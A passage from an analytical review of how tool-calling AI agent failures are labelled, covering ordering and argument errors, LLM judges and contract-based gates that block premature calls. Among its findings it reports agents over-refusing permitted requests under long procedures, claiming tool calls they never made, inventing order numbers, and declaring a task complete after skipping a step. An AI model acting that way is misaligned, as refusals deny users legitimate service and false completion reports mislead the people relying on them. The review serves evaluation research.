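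The first experiment used a procedure for giving a device an IP address, the number that identifies it on a network. In the tested case, the agent had to authorize the device, look up the address already reserved for it, and register that address. Four Qwen models attempted this under four arrangements, with 50 runs for each combination. None of the 800 runs was labeled Wrong Order.

That result is weaker than it looks. The label applied only when the agent had called all three tools, so an agent that registered the address without authorizing the device would have skipped a prerequisite but not received the label. In one of the four arrangements, a single tool carried out the whole procedure, so the agent could not put the steps in the wrong order. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, made most of the errors, which included duplicate calls, premature stops and calls to tools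 outside the procedure.

In a second experiment, agents had to collect between 5 and 50 network statistics, each from its own tool, with 30 runs per model at each length. Two models became much less reliable by 20 steps. The third, Qwen3-Coder-Next, stayed nearly perfect up to 30 steps but declined substantially by 50. Premature Stop increasingly dominated the failures.

These tools all took a region as input and none needed another's output, so calling them out of order would have broken the instructions without violating a data dependency. The experiment is good evidence that agents abandon long lists, but it doesn't test how well they handle dependencies. A run is also less likely to qualify as Wrong Order as the list grows, since omitting even one tool out of 50 rules out that label.

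### When the first matching rule wins

*Beyond Ideal Instruction* does have a label that covers skipped prerequisites. Each of its tasks comes with a graph whose arrows show which tools must precede which, and a run succeeds only if it respects the arrows, includes the required calls and produces the right final state. For failed runs by four models, a language model then assigned one label. Its instructions list five rules and tell it to stop at the first match:

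1. Unauthorized Tool Invocation: the agent called a forbidden tool.
2. Premature Termination: a required write, meaning a call that changes the environment, is missing, and the agent made no writes at all.
3. Partial Completion: a required write is missing, but the agent made at least one other write.
4. Incorrect Tool Sequence: the run violates the graph, or lacks a required lookup or an accepted equivalent.
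5. Erroneous Parameter Assignment: the required writes don't match the expected values.

The evaluation program tests most of these conditions before the language model receives the run, so the labels depend more on the program's flags and the order of the rules than on the model's judgement.

Suppose an agent refunds a kettle before checking the policy and also forgets to notify the customer. If the notification counts as a write, the run is labelled Partial Completion and the ordering error is not counted. If the agent still refunds too early but notifies the customer and refunds the wrong amount, the run is labelled Incorrect Tool Sequence. The argument error is then left out, because parameter errors count only in runs without any of the earlier problems.

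As an exception to the fifth rule, the language model must choose Erroneous Parameter Assignment with low confidence when the program marks a run as failed but records no reason. Some runs in that category may therefore have failed for reasons unrelated to parameters.

Incorrect Tool Sequence was the most common label for all four models. The rules for missing writes are applied first, so the order of the rules can't explain why this label was more common than early stops. Its lead over parameter errors is less certain because a run with both a sequence error and a parameter error counts only as a sequence error.

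The label also includes runs in which the agent did nothing out of order. An agent can trigger it by using a reasonable lookup tool that isn't on the list of accepted equivalents, which is closer to an error of tool choice. Other such runs arise because the environments internally count some tools with names beginning in `get_`, `search_` or `list_` as writes, as the instructions warn.

A language model built these environments by sorting the tools into queries and state changes, then writing code for each one. It may have misclassified some lookups as state changes, or its code may give them a side effect, such as updating a record of recent searches. Whatever the cause, the scoring program then requires certain reads to come before those lookups. For example, if a task requires the agent to call `get_customer` first and the environment counts `search_orders` as a write, a run that searches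 the orders first is labeled an Incorrect Tool Sequence, even though the agent only read two things in an unexpected order and changed nothing of importance.

It is unclear how many runs this affects. The finding that agents often write before they read may well be true, but the size of the category doesn't cleanly measure how often they do.

### Keeping only the primary error

Hamad and colleagues designed their labels for repair. Their model, ToolCritic, inspects each response before the user sees it and, if it finds an error, explains the mistake to the assistant so that it can try again. They divide errors into eight types:

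| Label | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Tool-Prediction | Calls the wrong tool |
| Premature Invocation | Calls a tool before getting all the required information from the user |
| Required Arguments | Gets a required argument wrong |
| Optional Arguments | Omits, adds or gets wrong an optional argument |
| Non-invocation Confirmation | Claims to have called a tool without doing so |
| Non-invocation Hesitation | Delays a call although it has everything it needs |
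| Non-invocation Hallucination | Makes up information that it should have got from a tool |
| Observation Reasoning | Contradicts the tool's result |

The label Premature Invocation covers only one kind of ordering error: calls made before the user has provided necessary information. It applies to an assistant that books a table before asking for the date, but not to one that pays a refund before checking the policy, because the missing information is in the shop's system.

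Hamad and colleagues note that a premature call can lead to missing required or optional arguments, and ToolCritic then reports only the primary error. This makes sense for feedback, because an assistant that goes back and asks for a missing date will probably fill in the argument correctly too, making a second error label redundant. But the labels are less suitable for counting errors, since they omit argument errors that follow from a premature call.

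ToolCritic's test data also gave it little practice in choosing between labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet created 2,400 faulty dialogues, 300 for each error type, by adding a single mistake to a correct conversation and cutting off everything after it. The primary error was the one Claude had been told to add. ToolCritic detected roughly 90% of these errors, and about 80% of its alarms were correct. Those figures measure how well it recovers a known label, not how well it decides between two labels that both fit. Because every type has the same number of dialogues, the data also don't show how often each error occurs in practice.

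### Agent-Diff: an ordering label without a published rate

*Agent-Diff* comes closest to labeling ordering errors separately. It tests agents that write code to call the APIs of replicas of Box, Slack, Linear and Google Calendar. Its 224 tasks require at least 5.3 calls on average. In 147 of them, the agent has to look up identifiers that the request doesn't provide, so data dependencies are common.

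Scoring uses the difference between the database before the run, T_before, and after it, T_after:

added = T_after \ T_before

deleted = T_before \ T_after

Records that keep their identifier but change their contents count as modified. Each task has a set of assertions about these differences, such as that exactly one new event with a certain title exists. Every change must match an assertion or affect only fields that the task ignores, such as timestamps. Otherwise the run has a side effect, and the variable clean is 0 instead of 1:

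pass = clean · 1[every assertion holds]

score = Σ (clean · assertions that hold) / Σ (all assertions)

with both sums over tasks. Without API documentation, DeepSeek-v3.2 did best among nine models, with a score of 88.1% and a pass rate of 76%. Llama 4 Scout did worst, with 38.0% and 29%.

Like other final-state checks, this score ignores the order of calls, so information about order has to come from the labels.

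Gemini 3 Flash assigned them to 4,032 trajectories, one for each combination of model, task and documentation condition (none, or documentation for the relevant service). It received the trajectory, a good run of the same task for comparison, and the scores of both. For each of 31 error types, it then had to decide whether the error was present and give an example. The types most relevant to order and arguments are these:

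| Error type | Instruction to the judge | Published group |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency ordering | The agent performs actions in the wrong sequence | Reasoning failures |
| Infinite loop | It repeats identical actions without progress | Reasoning failures |
| State tracking | It forgets earlier actions or repeats finished ones | Reasoning failures |
| Assumption | It guesses a default or how the API behaves without checking | Reasoning failures |
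| Incomplete execution | It never attempts some of the planned subtasks | Incomplete execution |
| Premature termination | It stops early because it believes the task is complete | Incomplete execution |
| Parameter misuse | It uses a wrong parameter name, type, structure or field | Parameter errors |
| Parameter hallucination | It presents an invented value as true | Parameter errors |

The instructions distinguish a wrong sequence from an omitted step. An agent that checks the policy too late has a dependency ordering error, while one that never checks it may instead have an incomplete execution. Both are ordering errors, but they end up in different groups. The judge also had to ignore missing logins because the test environment handled authentication automatically, so the results exclude login, the most familiar state precondition.

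After excluding 77 trajectories with missing or invalid labels, the researchers published rates for six groups. The figures are percentages of all runs, including successful ones:

| Model | Reasoning failures | Parameter errors | Hallucination | Incomplete execution | Execution errors | Wrong endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 32.0 | 24.1 | 12.3 | 8.0 | 10.2 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1 | 34.1 | 34.1 | 23.0 | 9.9 | 2.7 |
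| Devstral-2512 | 42.1 | 34.7 | 20.0 | 13.7 | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| Kimi-K2-0905 | 44.6 | 34.4 | 30.8 | 22.6 | 12.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 52.3 | 43.7 | 30.8 | 21.7 | 15.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 60.6 | 49.1 | 45.9 | 30.5 | 25.8 | 6.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.8 | 39.6 | 48.4 | 44.3 | 18.6 | 5.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 63.0 | 50.9 | 48.6 | 38.9 | 20.2 | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86.5 | 80.9 | 61.7 | 64.3 | 45.4 | 35.0 |
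| All models | 53.6 | 43.3 | 36.8 | 29.5 | 19.6 | 10.3 |

An endpoint is the address of one API function, so calling the wrong endpoint is roughly the same as choosing the wrong tool. Execution errors are badly formatted calls and code that fails when it runs.

The row for all models adds up to 193%, so the average run had errors from about two groups. Reasoning failures were more common than parameter errors for every model, but the reasoning group combines 16 types, including mistakes with dates, arithmetic and the word "not". Ordering errors could therefore make up most of the reasoning group's 53.6% or almost none of it.

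The same group includes loops, so its rate doesn't show how common loops are. A separate analysis of how agents respond to obstacles gives a rough indication. Among runs with an identifiable response, 12.1% included retrying exactly the same action, and for Llama 4 Scout the figure was 40.8%. However, these figures would also include runs with a single sensible retry after a timeout.

The groups can be hard to tell apart even in the published examples. *Agent-Diff* illustrates a reasoning failure with a GPT-oss-120b run in which the agent planned to delete an old calendar, did every step except the deletion, and reported that everything was complete. Under the judge's instructions, this is an omitted subtask or a premature termination, both of which belong to incomplete execution. The run may have had labels from both groups, but a reader told only that it was a reasoning failure would probably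 not guess that the agent had left out a step.

No run labeled as incomplete execution passed, with or without documentation. This follows from the scoring rather than from the agents' behavior, because an assertion fails if an agent never makes a required change. Such a run could pass only if the agent returned to the missing step or the label was wrong.

### One skipped lookup, several names

The schemes differ considerably in how they label the skipped lookup, in which the agent passes the invented order number 7741 instead of calling `find_order`. The policy check and the refund could both go through on another customer's order, and the agent would then send the notification.

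Garigipati and colleagues would label this error Wrong Tool, because the agent passed a wrong parameter to the right tool. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* would label it Incorrect Tool Sequence. Its rules for missing writes don't apply, because all the required writes occurred. The remaining rules are applied in order, so the missing lookup matches the fourth rule before the wrong order number can match the fifth.

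The following table applies the published definitions to this run and three variants. In the second column, the agent skips the lookup but happens to guess the right number, 3052. The label assignments are constructed, and a human or model grader might choose different labels where the definitions are vague.

| Taxonomy | Skipped lookup, wrong number | Skipped lookup, lucky guess | Refund before policy check | Wrong amount only |
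|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokane and colleagues | Insufficient API Calls and Incorrect Argument Value | Insufficient API Calls | No label | Incorrect Argument Value |
| Garigipati and colleagues | Wrong Tool | No clear label | Wrong Order | Wrong Tool |
| *Beyond Ideal Instruction* | Incorrect Tool Sequence | Incorrect Tool Sequence | Incorrect Tool Sequence | Erroneous Parameter Assignment |
| Hamad and colleagues | Required Arguments or Non-invocation Hallucination | Non-invocation Hallucination | No clear label | Required Arguments |
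| *Agent-Diff* | Parameter errors, probably with another group | Parameter errors, probably with another group | Reasoning failures | Parameter errors |

All five taxonomies have a suitable label when only the amount is wrong, although Garigipati and colleagues group this label with tool-choice errors. The taxonomies differ most on the skipped lookup, which involves both an ordering error and an argument error.

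Only *Beyond Ideal Instruction* gives the same label to the first three runs, each of which violates a dependency. It gives the run with the wrong amount a different label. For clean examples like these, its rules separate ordering errors from argument errors better than the other four schemes do. The rules work less well for runs that contain several independent errors and for lookups that its environments treat as writes.

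If an agent skips a lookup but guesses the identifier correctly, Garigipati and colleagues' Wrong Tool label no longer applies, because it depends on the value and not on the missing step. Incorrect Tool Sequence, which belongs to a different scheme, still applies because the lookup is missing. Frequent correct guesses would therefore lower the error count under the first scheme but not under the second.

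### How precedence changes the shares

The effect on published percentages can be large. Suppose 100 runs fail, 40 with only an ordering error, 40 with only an argument error, and 20 with both. Three reasonable rules give different results:

| Rule | Ordering errors | Argument errors |
|---|---|---|
| Count every error | 60% | 60% |
| Check order first and stop | 60% | 40% |
| Check arguments first and stop | 40% | 60% |

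A paper using the second rule would conclude that agents mostly struggle with order, and a paper using the third would conclude the opposite from the same runs. If a share p of failures has both errors and each failure gets only the first label that applies, the share recorded under the label checked second falls by p. This overlap may be high for agents that invent identifiers instead of looking them up, since each skipped lookup tends to produce a wrong argument as well.

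Precedence can also create a false trend across easy and hard tasks. *ToolWeaver* (Fang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training models to choose among nearly 47,000 tools, describes an agent's step as planning, choosing a tool, generating its parameters and reading the result. A grader looking for the first error will naturally check the parameters only after the plan and the choice of tool.

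Consider such a grader with three checks: whether the run has the right number of calls, whether it has the right tools, and whether the arguments are correct. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of failing each check, and assume for simplicity that they are independent. The share of failures labeled as argument errors is then

(1 − a)(1 − b)c / (1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c))

Suppose that on easy tasks, 20% of runs have the wrong number of calls, 20% have a wrong tool, and 20% have a wrong argument. Argument errors then make up 26% of the labels. On hard tasks, suppose these probabilities are 70%, 20% and 30%. Argument errors are more common than on easy tasks, but their share of the labels falls to 9%, because most runs fail the first check, on the number of calls, and never reach the third, on arguments.

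Real errors aren't independent, so these numbers illustrate the effect but don't estimate its size. Still, when a study finds fewer argument errors on longer tasks, agents may have handled the arguments better, or more of their runs may have failed an earlier check.

### What can be compared?

Error shares from different papers often have different denominators as well as different rules. *Agent-Diff* divides by all runs, including successful ones. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* divides by failed runs, FuncBenchGen by the number of errors, and Kokane and colleagues by the maximum number of steps. The 43.3% of runs with parameter errors in Agent-Diff therefore can't be compared with the 20.4% of GPT-5's errors that FuncBenchGen labels Incorrect Value, and the tasks and models also differ.

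Comparisons within one paper are safer because the rules and denominators stay the same, but the order in which the rules are applied can still distort them. If a stronger model stops early less often, more of its failed runs will reach the later rules, so sequence or parameter errors may make up a larger share of its failures even though it makes fewer of both. A rate among all runs is less misleading than a share among failures, provided that each error is counted separately.

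The label "parameter error" also needs to be divided. Cheng and colleagues distinguish between values from the request and values from earlier calls, which helps. But a grader also needs a record of missing prerequisites to tell whether an agent skipped `find_order` or called it and copied the number incorrectly.

Some of the missing figures may not require new experiments. Gemini 3 Flash gave each Agent-Diff trajectory a separate yes or no for dependency ordering, so a rate could be calculated for that label alone. The evaluation program in *Beyond Ideal Instruction* has separate flags for violated precedence and mismatched writes. Counts of failed runs with each flag alone and with both would let readers calculate the shares under any order of rules, although the misclassified lookups would need correcting first.

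## Can language-model judges spot a broken dependency?

An LLM judge is attractive for scoring the order of calls because it needs only the request, the tool descriptions and the calls themselves. It doesn't need a list of correct sequences or a dependency graph, which takes an expert to write. Benchmarks that rely on LLM judges seldom measure the judges' accuracy.

### How AgentJudgeBench tests judges

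*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, August 2026), a benchmark from ServiceNow, compares six judges with a scoring program. It has 3,808 synthetic requests from 15 business domains. Each request comes with 8 to 19 tools and a reference trajectory of two to five calls. The dependencies between calls take six shapes, including a simple chain and a "fan-in", where several independent calls must finish before another call can combine their results.

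Every request has easy, medium and hard versions that share the same reference trajectory. The hard version is vaguer but not longer. Three language models checked a sample of 198 requests. All three agreed that the hard version was harder than the medium one in 93.9% of cases, but that it still required the same calls in only 76.8%. Some hard requests may therefore allow other plans, and a judge that accepts one of these would be marked wrong.

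Five models wrote complete plans without running any tools. The judges gave each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 for tool selection, parameter structure, sequence and coverage of the request. They scored each plan twice, with and without the reference trajectory in the prompt. Parameter structure covers only argument names, so a plan that specified a refund of $400 instead of $40 would lose no points.

The program calculates its own score for each of the four. For sequence, it compares tool names position by position. If the plan has calls c₁ … cₙ and the reference has r₁ … r_m, then

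p = (1/m) · Σ 1[c_k and r_k have the same tool name]

with the sum over the positions that both sequences have. If the judge gives the score ℓ, then

agreement = 1 − |p − ℓ|

The published figures average agreement over the four scores and all plans. The best judge's agreement fell from 92.1% on easy requests to 79.7% on hard ones without the reference, and from 94.0% to 83.4% with it. The judges made similar mistakes, so a panel of all six did no better than the best single judge. Letting one judge, QwQ-32B, reason before answering changed its agreement by at most 0.3 percentage points.

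### High agreement without much judgement

These percentages look respectable until one works out what a judge could get by giving every plan full marks. Its agreement on each score would be 1 − |p − 1| = p, so its average would equal the average score that the program gave the plans. Verma and colleagues publish those averages, and the comparison for hard requests is unflattering:

| Model that wrote the plans | Always giving full marks (%) | Six judges without the reference (%) | Six judges with the reference (%) |
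|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.5 | 83.3–84.6 | 82.2–87.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0 | 81.1–81.7 | 78.1–84.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4 | 75.9–79.0 | 78.7–84.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | 78.4–81.2 | 77.6–81.4 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.5 | 69.0–73.3 | 73.4–77.8 |

The first column may be off by about a point because the averages could weight the six shapes differently. Still, on plans by Llama-3.3-70B, judges without a reference did no better than approving every plan. They did better on the other models' plans, beating that baseline by up to about eight points. The judges were instructed to give full marks unless they found a clear structural violation, which encourages leniency. That also helps explain why the six judges, though very different in size, averaged within two points of each other on hard requests without a reference.

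The scoring program also marks down harmless swaps in call order. In one published example, a customer asks whether a purchase looks abnormal. The agent has to calculate how unusual the amount and the timing are, in either order, and then combine the two results. Llama-3.3-70B's plan reversed the first two calls. The judge, QwQ-32B, gave the sequence full marks, which is right under the dependency graph. The program gave it 0.33, so the judge's verdict counted as a large disagreement.

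By the same rule, the harmless swap in the kettle refund (B A C D E) and the refund issued before the policy check (A B D C E) both score 0.6. A judge that scores the first 1 and the second 0 has judged the dependencies perfectly, but its average agreement with the rule is 50%. Average agreement rises to 90% for a judge that can't distinguish the two orders and scores both 0.5.

Verma and colleagues checked the program's sequence scores against human judgment. Annotators accepted the score in 117 of 120 hard cases. However, only one person reviewed each case, and seeing the score before deciding may have influenced them.

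### The cloud-budget case

In another example, a user's cloud bill has reached $4,800 in 15 days, when normal spending is $250 a day. The user wants to know what is going on and whether the remaining ten days will exceed the $8,000 budget. The agent plans two calls, and the first needs a `predicted_trend` input. The request doesn't supply this value and no earlier call produces it, so the plan breaks a data dependency.

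Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the sequence a score of 1 when the prompt included the correct reference trajectory, and described the two tools as independent and able to run in any order. Without the reference, it identified the missing input and gave a score of 0. The program's score was 0.33, so including the reference reduced the judge's agreement with the program from 0.67 to 0.33.

The judge's score of zero is easy to defend, but the program's low score doesn't confirm it, because the program compares only tool names. Its score of 0.33 means that one of three positions matched, and it would have been the same if the agent had obtained a valid trend from somewhere. The prompts also tell judges to assume that symbolic references between calls are valid and not to penalize placeholders, so judges that follow these instructions may overlook this kind of error.

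### Does showing the reference usually hurt?

Verma and colleagues call the effect over-anchoring, where the judge relies on the reference instead of checking the plan. They counted 1,322 similar cases among Gemini's verdicts on hard requests, across all four scores, not just sequence. If the count includes plans by all five models, that is about 7% of them. The worked examples all come from Gemini and were chosen because it did worse with the reference, so they can't show how common the effect is in other judges.

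The averages for the sequence score are more informative:

| Judge | Agreement on sequence without the reference (%) | With the reference (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.4 | 64.2 | −16.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.7 | 72.3 | −8.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.1 | 78.0 | −2.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79.4 | 82.9 | +3.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.9 | 84.8 | +4.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.5 | 86.4 | +6.9 |

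The reference lowered agreement for the three closed models, by widely varying amounts, and raised it for the three open-weight ones. The cloud-budget case is therefore not typical of judges in general.

The drop in agreement could come from leniency, from excessive penalties, or from judges correctly accepting swaps that the program penalizes. Verma and colleagues suggest that the closed models penalize plans that work but differ from the reference order. In the cloud-budget case, however, Gemini became too lenient. The program also penalizes harmless swaps, so a judge that made moderate deductions for them would agree with it more closely.

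A control experiment replaced the reference with one from a different request. On hard requests, Gemini's agreement was 78.9% whether it was given the right reference or the wrong one, and 84.6% when it was given none. The main results give 82.2% for the right reference in the same setting, so the exact tie is doubtful. A judge that carefully compared a plan with an unrelated reference would find almost nothing in common and reject nearly every plan. Gemini evidently didn't do that, so something other than the reference's content probably caused much of the drop from 84.6%. One possible cause is the wording of the prompts, because the judge is asked whether prerequisites come earlier when it has a reference, and whether analysis comes before decisions when it doesn't.

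### Agent Seer's separate scores

A judge can also score order and arguments separately without any reference. *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) describes a system from Apple that reads the specifications of a set of tools and writes test scenarios for agents, each with a request and the calls that should fulfil it. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote 337 scenarios for seven sets of tools, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the planned calls. The results below therefore describe errors in the generated scenarios, not in agents' runs.

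| Score | Perfect (%) | Partial (%) | Zero (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use (was a tool needed?) | 98 | 1 | 1 |
| Selection | 77 | 19 | 4 |
| Order (181 records with several tools) | 71 | 19 | 10 |
| Arguments | 42 | 57 | 1 |

The 10% figure for order counts only scores of zero, while the 58% figure for arguments counts every score below perfect, so the two can't be compared directly. Imperfect scores made up 29% of order scores and 58% of argument scores. If only a zero counts as failure, order did worse, at 10% compared with 1% for arguments.

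The argument score is the average of six parts: completeness, name, value, type, format and relevancy. Under the judge's instructions, an error in one part can lower the scores for others. A missing or misnamed required parameter also sets value, type and format to zero, and a wrong value also lowers type, format and relevancy. If an otherwise perfect call has one wrong value that scores zero, losing only the value part would leave an argument score of 5/6, or 0.83. Because type, format and relevancy also drop to zero, the score is 2/6, or 0.33.

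The cascade lowers the average argument score but doesn't change the share of perfect scores, since a single wrong value already rules out a perfect score. It rarely produces a zero, because some parts are usually still correct. The order score has no such cascade, so neither the averages nor the zeros are directly comparable between the two kinds of error.

The judge may not have applied the cascade consistently. It deducted marks for values in 240 records but for relevancy in only 53, so at least 187 records had a flawed value and full marks for relevancy. Perhaps most of these flaws were too slight to trigger the rule, or perhaps the judge ignored it.

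Skipped prerequisites further complicate the comparison because the order score doesn't apply to plans with only one call. A plan that only issues a refund, using the invented order number 7741, would lose marks for selection and arguments but would be left out of the order statistics.

When Karumuri and colleagues had a Qwen model repeat the scoring, the overall tool-calling scores correlated at 0.79 and wrong values were again the most common argument problem. The results are therefore less likely to reflect a quirk of one model family. However, both judges could make the same mistake, and no person checked either of them.

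### Rules for calls, a judge for dependencies

*MCP-BENCH* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) combines rules with a language-model judge. It has 104 tasks on 28 live servers with 250 tools. The servers return real data, such as clinical trials currently recruiting patients, so a fixed answer key would soon be out of date.

The introduction lists dependency order among the rule-based checks, but the section on scoring defines only three rules:

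- the share of calls that name an existing tool
- the share of those calls whose arguments fit the tool's schema
- the share of all calls that run without an error

None of them tests whether calls are made in the right order. The third rate would fall if a server rejected a call made too early, but it would also fall if a call failed for any other reason. A call that was made too early but succeeded would not lower any of the rates.

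The judge, o4-mini, scores dependency order as "dependency awareness". It also scores parameter accuracy and four other qualities, each from 1 to 10. Its prompt includes the request, a more explicit version of the task, a summary of the trajectory and a dependency analysis that the agent was not given. Wang and colleagues shuffle the questions five times and average the results to reduce the effect of question order.

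The same models performed very differently in the two halves of the evaluation. GPT-4o's arguments fitted the schema in 98.3% of calls, but it scored only 0.587 for parameter accuracy and 0.405 for dependency awareness. GPT-5 had the best dependency score, 0.649, and llama-3-1-8b the worst, 0.221. The dependency scores are ratings, not the share of dependencies each agent respected, so GPT-5's score doesn't mean that it broke 35% of them.

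Giving the judge a dependency analysis is a sensible compromise, because the judge doesn't have to work out the prerequisites alone and can still accept an unexpected route. However, o4-mini also generated the tasks from such an analysis. People inspected the results, but the scores would not account for any prerequisite that both the model and the inspectors missed. A summarized trajectory may also omit details the judge needs, such as which call an identifier came from.

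### Tracing linked errors

A single skipped lookup can lead to a wrong order number, a policy check on the wrong purchase and a refund to a stranger. A judge that reports only one error per run leaves out most of this chain, and one that lists every error separately doesn't show how they are connected. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, September 2026) gives the judge a graph of which errors tend to lead to which others.

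The nodes of this graph are kinds of error, not calls. An arrow from A to B requires two things of the annotated runs. When both errors occur, A must usually come first, and B must be more common in runs with A than in runs without it. The strength of the link is

w(A, B) = √( Prec(A, B) · [P(B | A) − P(B | no A)] )

where Prec is the share of runs with both errors, at different steps, in which A comes first. Suppose skipped lookups precede wrong arguments in 90% of such runs, and wrong arguments occur in 60% of runs with a skipped lookup and 20% of the others. The strength is then √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6.

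Hard tasks could produce both errors without either causing the other, so Hou and colleagues also test the more promising links. They have a language model repair error A in a recorded run, regenerate the agent's later reasoning, and have another model check whether error B has disappeared. Keeping the original tool results makes the test cleaner, but the test seems poorly suited to a missing lookup, because the repaired run would need a result that the original run never obtained.

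The judge first lists the errors it finds using the whole graph, then looks again for errors that the graph links to the ones it found. On runs from GAIA, a test of general assistants, this raised GPT-oss-120B's score for identifying kinds of error from 25.8 to 37.2 out of 100. Its score for getting both the kind and the location right rose from 4.6 to 9.5. On runs from a software repair benchmark, its score for getting both right stayed at zero.

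On MAST, the collection of multi-agent failures, the same judge found 18.7% of the annotated errors instead of 9.5%, but only about 29% of the errors it reported were correct. The graph came from all the annotated runs, apparently including the test runs, which may have helped the judge somewhat. Because the judge usually can't name both an error and its location, it can't yet be trusted to trace a failure back to the call where it began.

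### Narrower questions

Judges do better in some other studies. Verma and colleagues cite 87.1% agreement between ChatGPT and people on whether a run had passed in ToolLLM, an earlier benchmark. They also cite 88 to 96% agreement with people for a panel of three judges on tasks with maps. These are verdicts on whole runs, so they don't establish that the judges could find a call made too early.

In the most relevant success, a distillation study by Kong and colleagues, a human agreed with the judge on 118 of 120 sampled calls. The judge had to decide whether a call depended on an unanswered request. That is a question about order, but it specifies the prerequisite, and all the evidence is close together in the conversation. Judges in AgentJudgeBench instead assess whether a whole plan is logical. When they saw the reference, they agreed with human-corrected scores on hard requests only 68.0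 to 79.4% of the time.

The gap suggests asking judges about one dependency at a time, but it doesn't measure how much a narrow question helps, because the models, samples and scales all differ. In the kettle example, the judge would be asked whether the agent had read the policy check's result before it requested the refund. If only one tool can provide that result, a simple program can answer the question with less compute. A judge is more useful when the same fact could come from several tools or from the customer's message.

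## Does success rise when the correct order is enforced?

Researchers use metrics, labels and judges to try to explain a failure from a finished run. They can also intervene by putting a program between the agent and its tools that blocks any call whose prerequisites are unmet, then checking whether more tasks succeed. If a task still fails, an early call that went through can't be the cause. Retraining a model, as in the distillation and orchestration studies, can also change the order of its calls, but it changes other behavior too.

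Such a program, often called a gate, can only allow or refuse the agent's calls. In the kettle example, it can block the refund until the agent has checked the policy, but it can't make the agent check the policy or notify the customer afterwards. A gate may therefore turn some ordering errors into unfinished tasks.

### Contracts on SOPBench

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, built a gate from rules about sequences of calls, which they call contracts. A rule that requires a policy check before any refund reads

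(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund

where ¬ means "not", U "until", ∨ "or" and G "always". Either the agent issues no refund until it has made the check, or it never issues one. The software tests every proposed call against the rules before the call runs. If it blocks a refund, it can return a message telling the agent to call `check_policy` first. Contracts can also limit values, such as the amount of a refund, so they enforce more than order.

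The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, with 40 tasks in each of seven domains. Success is the share of permitted tasks in which the agent reached the customer's goal. Safety is the share of forbidden tasks in which the forbidden action did not go through. An agent that refused everything would score 0% on success and 100% on safety.

| Condition | Success (%) | Safety (%) |
|---|---|---|
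| Unaided agent, without the procedure | 91 | 32 |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64 | 94 |
| Second model judges each call | 24 | 98 |
| Contracts | 90 | 98 |

Success was 26 points higher with contracts than with prompting, but no higher than for the unaided agent. The unaided agent had not seen the procedures, and success was scored on the outcome, so the agent could reach 91% by doing what customers asked. Its safety score was low because it did not know the rules, so the score is weak evidence of how well it orders steps.

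Contracts didn't change the agent's success rate on permitted tasks in banking (70%) or the library domain (80%). Early calls probably don't explain the remaining failures. Some of the banking failures may come from errors in the benchmark, since Yu and colleagues found two banking goals that no agent can complete because the simulator handles credit cards incorrectly. In healthcare, contracts lowered success from 90% to 83%. The agent didn't try again after receiving the message about the blocked call, although it was free to do so.

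### Why prompting fails as rules accumulate

The gap between prompting and contracts widens with the number of constraints in a procedure:

| Constraints | Unaided: success (%) | Prompted: success (%) | Prompted: safety (%) | Contracts: success (%) | Contracts: safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 93 | 87 | 100 | 78 | 100 |
| 3–4 | 82 | 62 | 98 | 77 | 100 |
| 5–6 | 84 | 73 | 83 | 86 | 100 |
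| 7–9 | 90 | 48 | 90 | 83 | 92 |
| 10 or more | 100 | 18 | 84 | 100 | 100 |

Xiao and colleagues attribute the fall from 87% to 18% to over-refusal, where the prompted agent turns down requests it should grant. The other columns support this explanation. The unaided agent completed all the permitted tasks with ten or more constraints, so the actions were not too hard. The prompted agent also stayed fairly safe, as an agent that refuses too often would.

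Small errors in judging individual conditions could produce such a fall. Suppose every condition must hold, and the agent wrongly decides that a satisfied condition has failed with probability e, independently each time. It then grants a permitted request with n conditions with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If an agent has an independent 10% chance of error on each condition, it grants 81% of permitted requests with two conditions but only 28% of those with twelve. This is only an illustration, and some prompted agents may have got lost in a long series of checks instead of refusing. With contracts, the agent doesn't have to consider all the rules at once, because a contract's refusal can include the next missing step.

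For procedures with one or two constraints, the success rate was 93% for the unaided agent, 87% with prompting and 78% with contracts. Contracts therefore lowered success on simple tasks, although the overall averages are almost equal.

Safety under prompting fell to 45% with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, while contracts kept it at 98%. Success under contracts fell from 90% to 68%. The rules blocked the same kinds of calls for both models, so the weaker one must have failed more often for other reasons, such as giving up after a refusal.

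Order may also account for little of the gain in safety. In a replay of recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models, between 74 and 100% of the violations that the contracts caught in each model's runs concerned values or thresholds. Blocking a violation of this kind, such as a transfer that is too large, does not correct the order of calls. The replay missed about a quarter of 5,435 unsafe runs, so the share among all violations could differ.

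Order was a larger problem for o4-mini in another replay, on τ²-bench. The model acted before looking up the customer's data usage in 46% of the telecom runs it passed. The researchers only scored recorded runs, so the replay doesn't show whether blocking the early action would have changed the result.

### How the procedure is written, and what runs it

In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu and colleagues gave agents more help with order but did not block any calls. Their compiler turns a SOPBench procedure into a pseudo-code program that includes instructions for verifying each condition and puts any login a check needs before that check. If a required condition fails, the program branches to a refusal before it reaches the action the customer requested.

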